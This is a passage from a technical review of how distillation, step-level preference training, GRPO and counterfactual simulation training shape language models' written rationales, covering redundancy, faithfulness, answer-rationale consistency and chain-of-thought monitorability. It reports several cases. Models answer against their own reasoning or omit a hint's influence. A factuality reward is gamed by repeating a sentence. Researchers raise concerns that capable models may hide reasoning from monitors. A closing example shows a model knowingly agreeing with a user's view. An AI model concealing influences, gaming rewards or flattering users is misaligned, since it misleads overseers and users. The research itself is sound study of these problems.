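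| Dataset | Accuracy, supervised (%) | Accuracy, filter (%) | Accuracy, MARIO (%) | Diversity, supervised | Diversity, filter | Diversity, MARIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.64 | 61.57 | 65.07 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| QuaRel | 76.99 | 79.53 | 79.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65 | 65.86 | 66.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NumerSense | 46.23 | 51.76 | 55.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
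| QASC | 58.64 | 57.78 | 60.15 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On OpenBookQA, the filter and MARIO were almost equally accurate, but a majority of annotators preferred MARIO's rationale for 69.65% of questions and the filter's for 22.88%, and accepted both for 7.46%. Neither the filter nor reinforcement learning on answers can favour the better text. All three ticket rationales end in $26, so the filter would keep the repetitive and bare ones along with the linked one.

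Ramnath and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy does not naturally improve rationales. However, the annotators did not compare the rationales produced with filtering to the original student's, so the study does not show that filtering made rationales worse. On OpenBookQA, filtering slightly raised all three automatic quality scores.

Those scores do not explain the annotators' choices either. The filter and MARIO both scored 0.55 for plausibility and 0.99 for diversity, and their consistency scores were 0.08 and 0.09 respectively. The annotators must have responded to something that the rewards barely measure, such as length or clarity. Their judgements are evidence only of plausibility, since nobody tested whether the student's answers depended on the preferred rationales.

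In another experiment, the researchers rewarded factual correctness, as judged by a larger language model. The student started to write rationales such as "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Repeating a true statement was an easy way to stay factual. When they added the diversity reward to prevent this, the student wrote incomplete rationales instead. For example, when asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it wrote a rationale that only defined hypothermia.

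### Ranking a good step above a bad one

Two methods from 2024 apply preference training to single steps, using a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log [P(w | x) ÷ P₀(w | x)] − β log [P(l | x) ÷ P₀(l | x)] )

Here x is the question plus the steps so far, w is the preferred next step and l is the rejected one. P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy saved before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. At the start of this stage, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If w becomes twice as likely and l half as likely, with β = 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.56.

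Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took their preferred steps from the reference solutions to 7,473 GSM8K training problems. They made rejected steps in two ways. The first, digit corruption, replaces each digit with a random one, so "3 × 8 = 24, so the tickets cost $24" might become "7 × 1 = 58, so the tickets cost $03". In the second, a weaker model writes the next step. They randomised the digits in that step too, because it might be correct.

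They applied both versions to Falcon2-11B after supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | GSM8K (%) | AQuA (%) | ARC Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Supervised only | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Preference, corrupted digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Preference, steps from Gemma 2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Preference, steps from Llama 7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |

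Corrupting digits worked best on mathematics. The gain on AQuA was only nine of 254 questions, but training on AQuA's own problems raised the score further, to 37.40%.

A digit-corrupted pair can teach a model to calculate correctly and to carry the right numbers forward. In "50 − 24 = 26", for example, the preferred step uses the 24 from the previous step, and the corrupted version usually doesn't. The pair can teach very little about phrasing, because both steps have the same words. It also can't discourage redundancy. If the reference solution included "Checking: 3 × 8 = 24", that step would still be preferred, because the alternative would be the same check with wrong digits. Steps without digits drop out of the training data.

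Steps from a weaker model can differ from the reference solution in wording, length and the choice of what to do next, so the trained model could learn more about structure from them. But these differences are mixed with wrong numbers, and the preferred step always comes from the reference solution, so the trained model may just learn to sound more like the reference.

### Taking the pairs from a search

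Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, compared steps that the model itself wrote. Their method uses tree search, in which the model considers several continuations at each point:

1. Sample ten candidates for the next step.
2. Have the same model judge whether each is likely to help answer the question, and keep the best five.
3. Continue from those until the model states a final answer, then select the best path.
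4. Mark each step on the selected path as preferred, and the other candidates that followed the same earlier steps as rejected.

The researchers then apply the DPO loss to each pair, with β = 0.1. They do not use correct answers to select the path, so the model's errors of judgement can enter the training data.

They averaged accuracy over seven datasets covering questions, fact checking and arithmetic:

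| Model | Supervised training on selected paths (%) | Preference training on steps (%) | Tree search at test time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

Training on both the rejected and the selected steps worked better than training only to copy the selected ones. Models trained this way also performed about as well as tree search, which took over 50 times as long to answer.

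Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing whole rationales. Suppose the preferred one is "3 × 8 = 24. 50 − 24 = 26" and the rejected one is "3 × 8 = 24. 50 − 24 = 36". The log-probability of each splits into two parts:

log P(rationale) = log P(shared opening) + log P(rest | shared opening)

The loss depends on the difference between the two rationales, so the terms for their shared opening cancel, and the model gets no training on the multiplication or anything else before the final number. With step-by-step pairs, the multiplication is compared with its own alternatives, so it still contributes to the loss. On Bamboogle, the shared opening made up 28% of the text, and training on whole rationales gave worse results than supervised training.

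A step-by-step pair keeps the earlier steps fixed, so it can teach the model what to do next. After "the tickets cost $24", it could favour the subtraction over a repeat of the multiplication, provided the search selected the subtraction. If the winning path contained the repeat, training would favour the repeat. The instruction for judging candidates is to check whether a step "helps in partially or directly answering the original question", so a jump straight to $26 could also score well. No single pair indicates that a rationale is too long overall or that a step went unused later.

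Neither study measured the structure or faithfulness of the resulting rationales. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 37.9 seconds per question after preference training and 37.4 before, so its rationales probably stayed about the same length. Fine-tuning methods that use a graph of the links between steps target structure more directly.

### Redundancy in students of long-reasoning models

The rationales in these studies were short. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models write much longer ones, with repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and developers have distilled many smaller models from them. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in 21 models on 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

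Their program uses GPT-5 to split each rationale into steps, label what each step does and identify where it states an answer. It then builds a graph with shortcuts around repetitions, confirmed checks and corrected errors. Starting with the shortest route to a correct answer, GPT-5 judges whether the steps on that route are enough to derive the answer. The first route to pass is the shortest effective path, and

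redundancy = (number of steps − steps on the shortest effective path) ÷ number of steps

The repetitive ticket rationale has four steps, of which two are enough, so its redundancy is 0.5. The measure also counts failed attempts as redundant, even if they helped the model find the right approach.

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 149.8 steps and had a redundancy of 0.780. The six distilled models had redundancies between 0.699 and 0.754. Li and colleagues conclude that students inherit redundancy from their teacher. Supervised training makes this likely, since most of the steps a student copies from DeepSeek-R1 are not on the shortest path.

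The comparison alone does not establish inheritance, because Li and colleagues did not test the student models before distillation. Qwen3-30B, which was not in the distilled group, scored 0.688, almost as high as the lowest-scoring distilled model. The much lower scores of some proprietary models are also hard to compare. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.333, but it averaged about 390 tokens per step, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 29. The Gemini text they analysed was probably a summary of the model's reasoning.

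Li and colleagues also found that distilled models, after first stating an answer, were unusually likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as copying the form of reflection without the ability to verify. But most of these distilled models are also small and less accurate than the proprietary models, and a weak model might misjudge its own answers however it was trained.

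### Comparing students with their base models

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, did include the base models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert each rationale into a tree of partial solutions and a list of the model's moves between them. Each move is a calculation, a verification or a return to an earlier point. They then computed two similarities:

- Tree similarity compares the shapes of two trees. It is 1 minus the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree.
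- Jump similarity compares how often one type of move follows another, such as a verification after a calculation. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The students were 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Besides MATH-500, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The table compares each student with its base model and its teacher.

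| Student and task | Tree similarity to base | Tree similarity to teacher | Jump similarity to base | Jump similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

All the students moved between steps more like the teacher than like their base models. The evidence that they divided problems up like the teacher is weaker. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter student's trees were about as similar to the teacher's as to its base model's, and the larger student's were closer to its base model's. People who checked the extraction on MATH-500 judged about one in five conversions wrong, so small differences there mean little.

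Prompting had a similar effect. As Zeng and colleagues added more DeepSeek-R1 rationales to two other models' prompts, the models' moves became steadily more like DeepSeek-R1's, but their trees showed no clear trend. Habits such as checking and backtracking seem easier to copy than a way of breaking down a problem.

Compared with their base models, the students also checked their work more, continued more often after finding a correct solution, and more often rederived a solution. This is better evidence of inherited redundancy than CoTJudger's scores, but it doesn't separate the influence of this teacher from that of long rationales in general. Distilling the same base model separately from a concise teacher and a repetitive one would help distinguish the two.

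The share of attempted solutions that were correct often fell after distillation, but this doesn't necessarily mean the student became less capable. A model that tries three wrong solutions before finding the right one has a success rate of 25%, even though its final answer is correct. More attempts helped in the Game of 24, where exploration is useful, but helped less on MATH-500.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the 32-billion-parameter student with QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same base. QwQ-32B explored more, verified more and continued more often after reaching a correct solution, but the student had a higher success rate on MATH-500. The researchers call the comparison preliminary because the two models' training data and duration may differ greatly, so it cannot show which differences come from reinforcement learning.

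### When copied rationales help or harm the student

Training on rationales can also make a student less accurate than training on answers alone. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, using Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks. For each task, they collected 20,000 GPT-3.5 rationales that led to correct answers. They trained one model on both the rationales and the answers, and another on the answers alone. At test time, they used self-consistency with ten samples per question.

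Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. Better training settings reduced the drop to 4.7 points.

Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They defined confidence as the winning answer's share of the ten votes, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and computed

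calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70% has no calibration error on those answers. Training with rationales gave a lower calibration error than training on answers alone in 12 of the 18 tasks. On GSM8K, the error was 0.581 without rationales and 0.037 with them.

Changes in accuracy and calibration were closely correlated across tasks (r = 0.97), and Zhu and colleagues attribute both to task difficulty. Part of the correlation follows from how calibration error is calculated. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so raising accuracy reduces the error even if confidence stays the same.

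Rationales tended to help most on tasks where the answer-only model did badly. The published formula for this has a plus sign that would predict a gain of at least 67 points on every task. With the sign corrected to match the trend that the researchers describe, it becomes

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with answers only

By this formula, training on rationales lowers accuracy when the answer-only model already scores above about 84%. A model at that level can improve by at most 16 points, and a bad rationale can lead it to miss any of the many questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

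To find the cause of the harm, the researchers replaced the rationales for three tasks with blank markers of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the rationales' content had caused the loss, not their format or the extra tokens. The teacher's rationales were apparently sound, since a check of 360 with GPT-4o, followed by human review, found none unhelpful.

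The students' own rationales were worse. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the answer-only model got right. In 57 cases the rationale was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it merely repeated the question. In one question, Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV, and the student had to say who wakes up late. It used the phrasing of an argument without the reasoning, writing that Jeffrey stays up "because the other person wakes up late" and then "Therefore, the most likely option is Hunter".

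The answer failed to match the rationale in only two of the 100 cases. This result and the blank-marker experiment both suggest that these students' answers depended on their rationales, and that the bad rationales led to the wrong answers.

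## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Unlike a distilled student, which copies its teacher's rationales, a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own. With an outcome reward, a program checks only whether each rationale ended in the right answer. Many developers train models this way using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

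### One training step

For each training question, GRPO works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rationales, each with an answer, from the current model.
2. Give each sample a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compute each sample's advantage A, which compares its reward with the rest of the group.
4. Make every token more likely in samples with a positive advantage, and less likely in samples with a negative one.

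The advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

and the update increases the average, over all samples and the tokens in them, of

min( q × A, clip(q) × A )

Here q is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote the sample. Clipping keeps q within a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so pushing a token's probability further in a single step has no benefit. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

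All tokens in a sample share one advantage. Suppose the model writes these four rationales for the ticket question:

| Rationale | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24. Checking: 3 × 8 = 24. 50 − 24 = 26. | $26 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 × 8 = 25. 50 − 25 = 26. | $26 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 × 8 = 24. 50 − 24 = 36. | $36 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 × 8 = 24. Ana gets $24. | $24 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The redundant check gets the same +1 as the subtraction that produced the answer, and so do both calculations in the rationale whose errors cancel out. The correct multiplication gets −1 in the two rationales that end in a wrong answer. This update would tend to make the model start with "3 × 8 = 25" more often and with "3 × 8 = 24" less often.

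Over many groups, most of this noise averages out. Ignoring clipping and differences in length, the average push on a step is roughly proportional to

probability of the step × (chance of a right answer after it − average chance over all possible next steps)

An error such as "3 × 8 = 25" rarely leads to the correct answer, $26, so training will eventually discourage it. Training neither encourages nor discourages a check that does not affect the answer. Jumping straight to $26 earns as much reward as showing the full working if both are right equally often. Rewarding only the final answer therefore discourages errors that reduce accuracy, but it does not directly favour linked steps over redundant or missing ones.

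The advantages also depend on how many answers in the group are right. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one of 16 samples is right, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. A lucky guess on a hard question therefore gets almost four times the weight that a right answer gets in the ticket example.

### Answers that contradict their rationales

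In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. Some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A response earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and 1 if the answer was also right. The format reward hardly changes the advantages when every sample uses the format. If half the samples are right, for example, the right ones still get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

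As a proxy for faithfulness, they had Qwen3-32B judge whether the conclusion of each rationale matched the answer that followed. For example, a ticket rationale that concluded $24 would fail if the answer was $26. They acknowledge that this is weaker than faithfulness to the model's internal process. The judgements seem reliable, as three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark.

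Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose during training on five benchmarks, but the share of responses with both a right answer and a correct rationale that matched it generally fell. A growing number of right answers therefore came with a rationale that did not support them. The size of the decline is uncertain because changing the random seed sometimes affected training more than changing the data did.

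Under GRPO, a response that reasons its way to "left" and then answers "right" earns the full reward if "right" is correct. Training would make the reasoning and the answer agree more often only if that improved accuracy, and on these questions the rationale seems to help very little. Zhao and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning, using a prompt that made the models skip the reasoning. Across 25 comparisons, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.3 points.

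They also started the models' rationales with a misleading sentence. Several models still answered correctly, but often after a rationale that concluded the opposite. The models that resisted the misleading sentence best were also the least consistent, even when the researchers had not altered their rationales. Four proprietary models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably make answers inconsistent with rationales. It is unclear what their developers did differently. Their results with misleading sentences are also less comparable, because the researchers could only ask these models to start with the wrong reasoning and could not insert it.

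An obvious fix is to reward the model only when its answer is right and its rationale agrees with that answer. This preserved agreement. But Zhao and colleagues also combined this reward with training runs that included captions and rationale openings, some helpful and some misleading. In those runs, the model learned to follow the helpful ones, which was an easy way to earn full reward, but did not learn to tell them from the misleading ones.

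### Rationales that mention hints

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a more encouraging trend in monitorability, which is how well someone reading a rationale can detect what influenced the answer. They used GRPO to train two text models that could already write long rationales, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The main runs lasted 800 steps, with 16 samples per question and at most 4,096 tokens per response. The training data were 5,000 problems each in mathematics, programming and instruction following, plus 3,600 in science. Instruction-following problems ask for a response that meets constraints a program can check.

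Their main measure is a proxy for disclosure. They added a hint to each test question that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen B. Another model, the monitor, then read the rationale and judged whether it explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. The score is

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches, and specificity reflects how often it correctly reports no influence. Suppose a model picks B 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for 80% of its B answers. If the monitor finds an acknowledgement in 40% of the B answers, sensitivity is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. With a specificity of 0.9, the score would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

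The table shows average gains for the two models on science, programming and general questions:

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

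Some earlier researchers had described better monitorability as an automatic by-product of this kind of training. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on the training data. When they trained Qwen3-4B only on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and considerably on programming. Gains in accuracy also did not reliably predict gains in monitorability.

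The table probably exaggerates the early gains. Xiong and colleagues took the highest score among the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the first 300 steps. The highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the starting score even if training has no effect. Comparing later checkpoints with that peak also makes a plateau more likely. The 0.06 gain from science is especially weak evidence because of this selection.

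Training on instruction following seems to help most. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639 when it trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 steps on instruction following, compared with 0.542 without instruction following. The smaller model peaked at 0.566 with it and 0.420 without it. The runs with instruction following lasted 1,200 steps and the others 800, so part of the difference may come from the extra training.

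Xiong and colleagues looked for causes inside the models. Checkpoints with higher scores tended to have lower entropy, meaning their next tokens were more predictable. They also attended more to the prompt, both when reasoning and when answering, and less to the rationale when answering. The hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its written steps. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

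### How far the two studies conflict

Both results could be true of the same model. Its rationale could mention the professor's choice of B and argue for C before the model answers B, which discloses the hint but contradicts the reasoning. The model could also answer B after inventing an argument for it without mentioning the professor, in which case the rationale matches the answer but leaves out the hint's influence.

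The tasks also differ: Zhao and colleagues used simple visual questions that the models could answer about as well without reasoning, while many of the mathematics and programming problems that Xiong and colleagues used need several steps. On those problems, a model that ignored its own conclusions would probably lose accuracy, so GRPO would discourage ignoring them.

In a test closer to the vision study's, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a rationale and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints that disclosed more hints also followed the altered conclusion more often on most tasks. In the distilled model, the relationship between the two measures varied more across tasks. The Qwen3-4B result suggests that training strengthened the link between rationale and answer in that model, while the link weakened in the vision-language model.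 It also makes the attention result less worrying, because changing the text tests whether the answer depends on the rationale more directly than measuring attention does.

Entropy alone does not explain the difference, since it also fell during training in the vision study. However, Zhao and colleagues measured entropy over the answer options, while Xiong and colleagues measured it over the whole response. A better test would measure both agreement and disclosure on the same checkpoints, using some tasks that need written steps and some that do not.

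OpenAI researchers introduced this monitorability score in *Monitoring Monitorability* in 2025 and reported that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of frontier models at the time. This result is evidence against a general decline in disclosure, but it does not rule out the kind of contradiction that Zhao and colleagues found.

### Erasing and shuffling the rationale after training

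*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model can do without its rationale. A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do before writing something down. Each written token allows another pass through the layers. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure of fixed depth can reach. It proves that when a rationale is replaced with text that does not depend on the rationale's content, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

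One of their tasks is equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible orientations. For long enough series, the accuracy ceiling is barely above the 1.7% expected from guessing. The researchers trained small models to write the running result, then continued with GRPO or one of two similar algorithms, rewarding only the final answer. On series of 32 rotations, these models were right 70.9–80.4% of the time with their own rationales, and 1.4–1.9% of the time when the rationales were replaced with filler, random tokens or a template.

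They also edited the finished rationales of four open models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, replacing the rationale with filler lowered accuracy by 52–60 points, to between 13% and 33%. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as replacing it with filler, although the shuffled text often still contained the correct answer.

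He et al. repeated the tests on 19 checkpoints of Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, some with random rewards instead of correct ones. All showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that GRPO did not make the rationales dispensable, but not that rewarding right answers made the models depend on them. The original models already behaved this way, and random rewards contain no information about which rationales worked.

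Shuffling the sentences did no harm, which shows how limited the model's dependence on its rationale can be. If "50 − 24 = 26" comes before "3 × 8 = 24", the model can still find $26 in the text. Cutting rationales short had a similar result. When Qwen3-32B was given the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its rationale on AIME 2024, it answered 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% of the problems correctly. The visible part already contained the answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems, so the model seems mostly to have looked up an answer it had already written.

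The earlier steps may still have been essential to that answer, but these tests can't detect this because the researchers edited the rationale after the model had finished and did not let it continue reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test lets the model continue, so it is better suited to checking whether later steps use earlier ones.

The theory also fits the drift in the vision study, where the models hardly needed written steps. Even when a task does need them, the proof does not require the text to be faithful or readable to people.

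### Length, repetition and phrasing

GRPO's formula can affect the length of rationales directly. The original version averages the update over the tokens in each sample, then over samples. If the advantage is −1, a wrong rationale of 100 tokens therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 400 tokens gets 0.0025. Longer correct rationales also get less reward per token, so the effect on length depends on how often long rationales succeed. Some implementations average over all tokens together, which gives every token the same weight.

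Another reason checking can become a habit is that GRPO reinforces it if it catches occasional errors and so makes a right answer more likely. The reward doesn't penalize extra text, so training does little to discourage checking sums as easy as 3 × 8. This would fit the frequent verification that Zeng and colleagues saw in QwQ-32B, but comparing one model's redundancy score before and after GRPO would give much stronger evidence.

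Xiong and colleagues trained the distilled model on mathematics with maximum response lengths of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. Average monitorability was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29 respectively, while accuracy was slightly higher with the longer limits. They suggest that longer limits encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, but they did not measure redundancy. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer rationales are typically easier to monitor. The two findings are compatible, since a model may disclose more when it writes more on a given question, yet learn to write less informative rationales when training allows very long responses.

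Difficulty mattered more than length. Training on problems the model usually got wrong gave an average monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for problems it usually got right. On mathematics questions, the scores were 0.06 and 0.45. Xiong and colleagues think right answers were too rare for the model to settle on consistent patterns of reasoning. Rare successes also receive a large advantage, which may add to the problem if some of them are guesses.

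There is less evidence about phrasing. Xiong and colleagues report a fall in entropy, which means that the model's wording became more predictable, though not necessarily clearer. Different samples for the same question therefore probably became more alike. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the possibility that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning could make rationales drift away from legible language, since the model would learn less from human text and more from whatever earns reward. It also notes that rewarding the final output can change the rationale indirectly, because the same parameters may generate both. For example, training a model to give confident-sounding answers might also make its reasoning sound more confident.

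### What pretraining and later training each change

A model's ability to answer without a rationale depends heavily on pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates this ability from controllability, how well a model can control what its rationale contains when asked. Both are proxies for monitorability, because a model that can do more without writing may leave more out of its rationale, and one with more control over what it writes may be better able to hide something.

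Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models did better without written reasoning when their base model, the model that pretraining produces, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a rationale, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI expects the combination to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their rationales.

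draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without a rationale. It also discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. He and colleagues' small models show why extra depth could matter. Without a rationale, models with two layers could track about 8 rotations, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110. A deeper model still has a limit, but more problems fall below it, and for those problems the answer no longer has to depend on the text.

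On Xin's letter-swapping task, larger models followed their written steps more closely than smaller ones did, with or without further training after pretraining. Stronger models therefore do not necessarily ignore what they write.

The effect of later training on controllability is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training (all training after pretraining) and with longer reasoning. By November, its researchers had reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These findings may differ because post-training includes several methods besides reinforcement learning, or because the effect depends on the data. Measuring controllability at regular intervals during a single GRPO run, with the base model and data held fixed, would help separate these explanations.

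## Rewarding or penalising the text of the rationale

Any change an outcome reward makes to the rationale is a side effect. Developers can also target the text directly, by rewarding rationales with a desired property or penalising those with an unwanted one. The risk is that the model learns to write text that scores well while still reaching its answers the same way as before.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

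Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a proxy for faithfulness. They reward a model's rationales for helping a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer an altered question. They score the simulator against the answer the first model actually gives, right or wrong, whereas Yeo and colleagues scored their student model against the correct answer to the original question.

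Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) has five steps:

1. Create an altered version of each training question.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show the simulator the original question, the rationale, the answer and the altered question, and ask it to predict the model's answer to the altered question. The rationale passes if the prediction is right.
4. If no rationale for a question passes, have the model rewrite one, with up to ten attempts.
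5. Train the model to make passing rationales more likely and failing ones less likely, then repeat with the updated model.

The researchers alter questions in two ways. In the cue-based version, they add a cue to the original question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the altered question omits it. Suppose the ticket question offers $24 and $26, the professor favours $24, and the model would answer $26 without the cue. If the model writes "the tickets cost $24, so the answer is $24", the simulator will probably predict $24 for the altered question, and the rationale fails. "50 − 24 = 26, but I will go with the professor's $24" leads to the right prediction and passes. A rationale also fails if it credits the cue with an answer that the model would have given anyway. CST does not reward the model for resisting the cue.

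In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing a mineral mixture with a gas mixture or "most" with "least". Hase and Potts keep only questions on which the model and the simulator disagree, so the simulator can't succeed just by giving its own answer.

The training loss is

loss = −R log P(passing text) − 0.4 × R log(1 − P(failing text))

Each text consists of a rationale and its answer. The weight R depends on whether the rationale helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator given only the answer. Hase and Potts also train on some of the model's existing outputs for altered questions to keep those answers stable.

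They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Most runs used 1,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, all with two options. For cues, they report

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity and specificity mean much the same here as in Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score, so a simulator that never reports an influence scores zero.

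With gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering entailment, ethics and law. On the entailment questions, sensitivity rose from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the rationales.

Gains on the related questions were much smaller. Before training, access to the rationale raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points on both the entailment dataset and one of the ethics datasets. After training, the increase was 2.4 points on the entailment dataset and 3 points on the ethics dataset. On the other two datasets, the simulator improved about as much without the rationale as with it, because the model's answers had become more consistent. There was no gain on MMLU. Hase and Potts suggest that this method suits questions testing a skill better than questions testing knowledge,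 which is plausible, since a rationale about minerals may reveal little about what the model knows about gases.

Training with CST did better than prompting. One of the four instructions tried on Qwen3-235B described the simulation test. It helped, but CST's G-mean was still 25 points higher than the best prompt's. For gpt-oss-120b, asking for more reasoning effort made little difference. Larger models also gained more from training. On unseen cues, Qwen3-4B rose from about 35% to 61%, while Qwen3-235B rose from about 35% to 70%.

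### Rewriting unfaithful rationales

Hase and Potts tested the value of rewriting by training gpt-oss-120b on cued MMLU questions in two ways. One run used a single sample per question and rewrote the failures. The other used reinforcement learning alone, with eight samples per question.

| Measure | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | Over 10 hours |
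| G-mean on unseen cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average rationale length (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

The claim that rewriting is five times as efficient refers to this difference in running time. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce disclosures that the model writes. If the model disclosed a cue's influence in one sample out of ten, a set of eight samples would contain no disclosure 43% of the time. Rewriting instead prompts the model to state the influence, and nearly every rewrite passed.

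That advantage depends on the researchers knowing what the text should have contained. Related questions have no single missing fact to insert, and rewriting succeeded only 70–80% of the time, so the researchers combined it with 16 samples per question. The fivefold figure should not be expected to hold for these questions.

To explain the difference in length, Hase and Potts infer that longer samples were more likely to pass, so reinforcement learning favoured length as well as disclosure. They did not measure redundancy, but the rewritten rationales show that disclosure did not require the extra 50 words.

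In one example, a user describes eating the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally disagree with her, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her.

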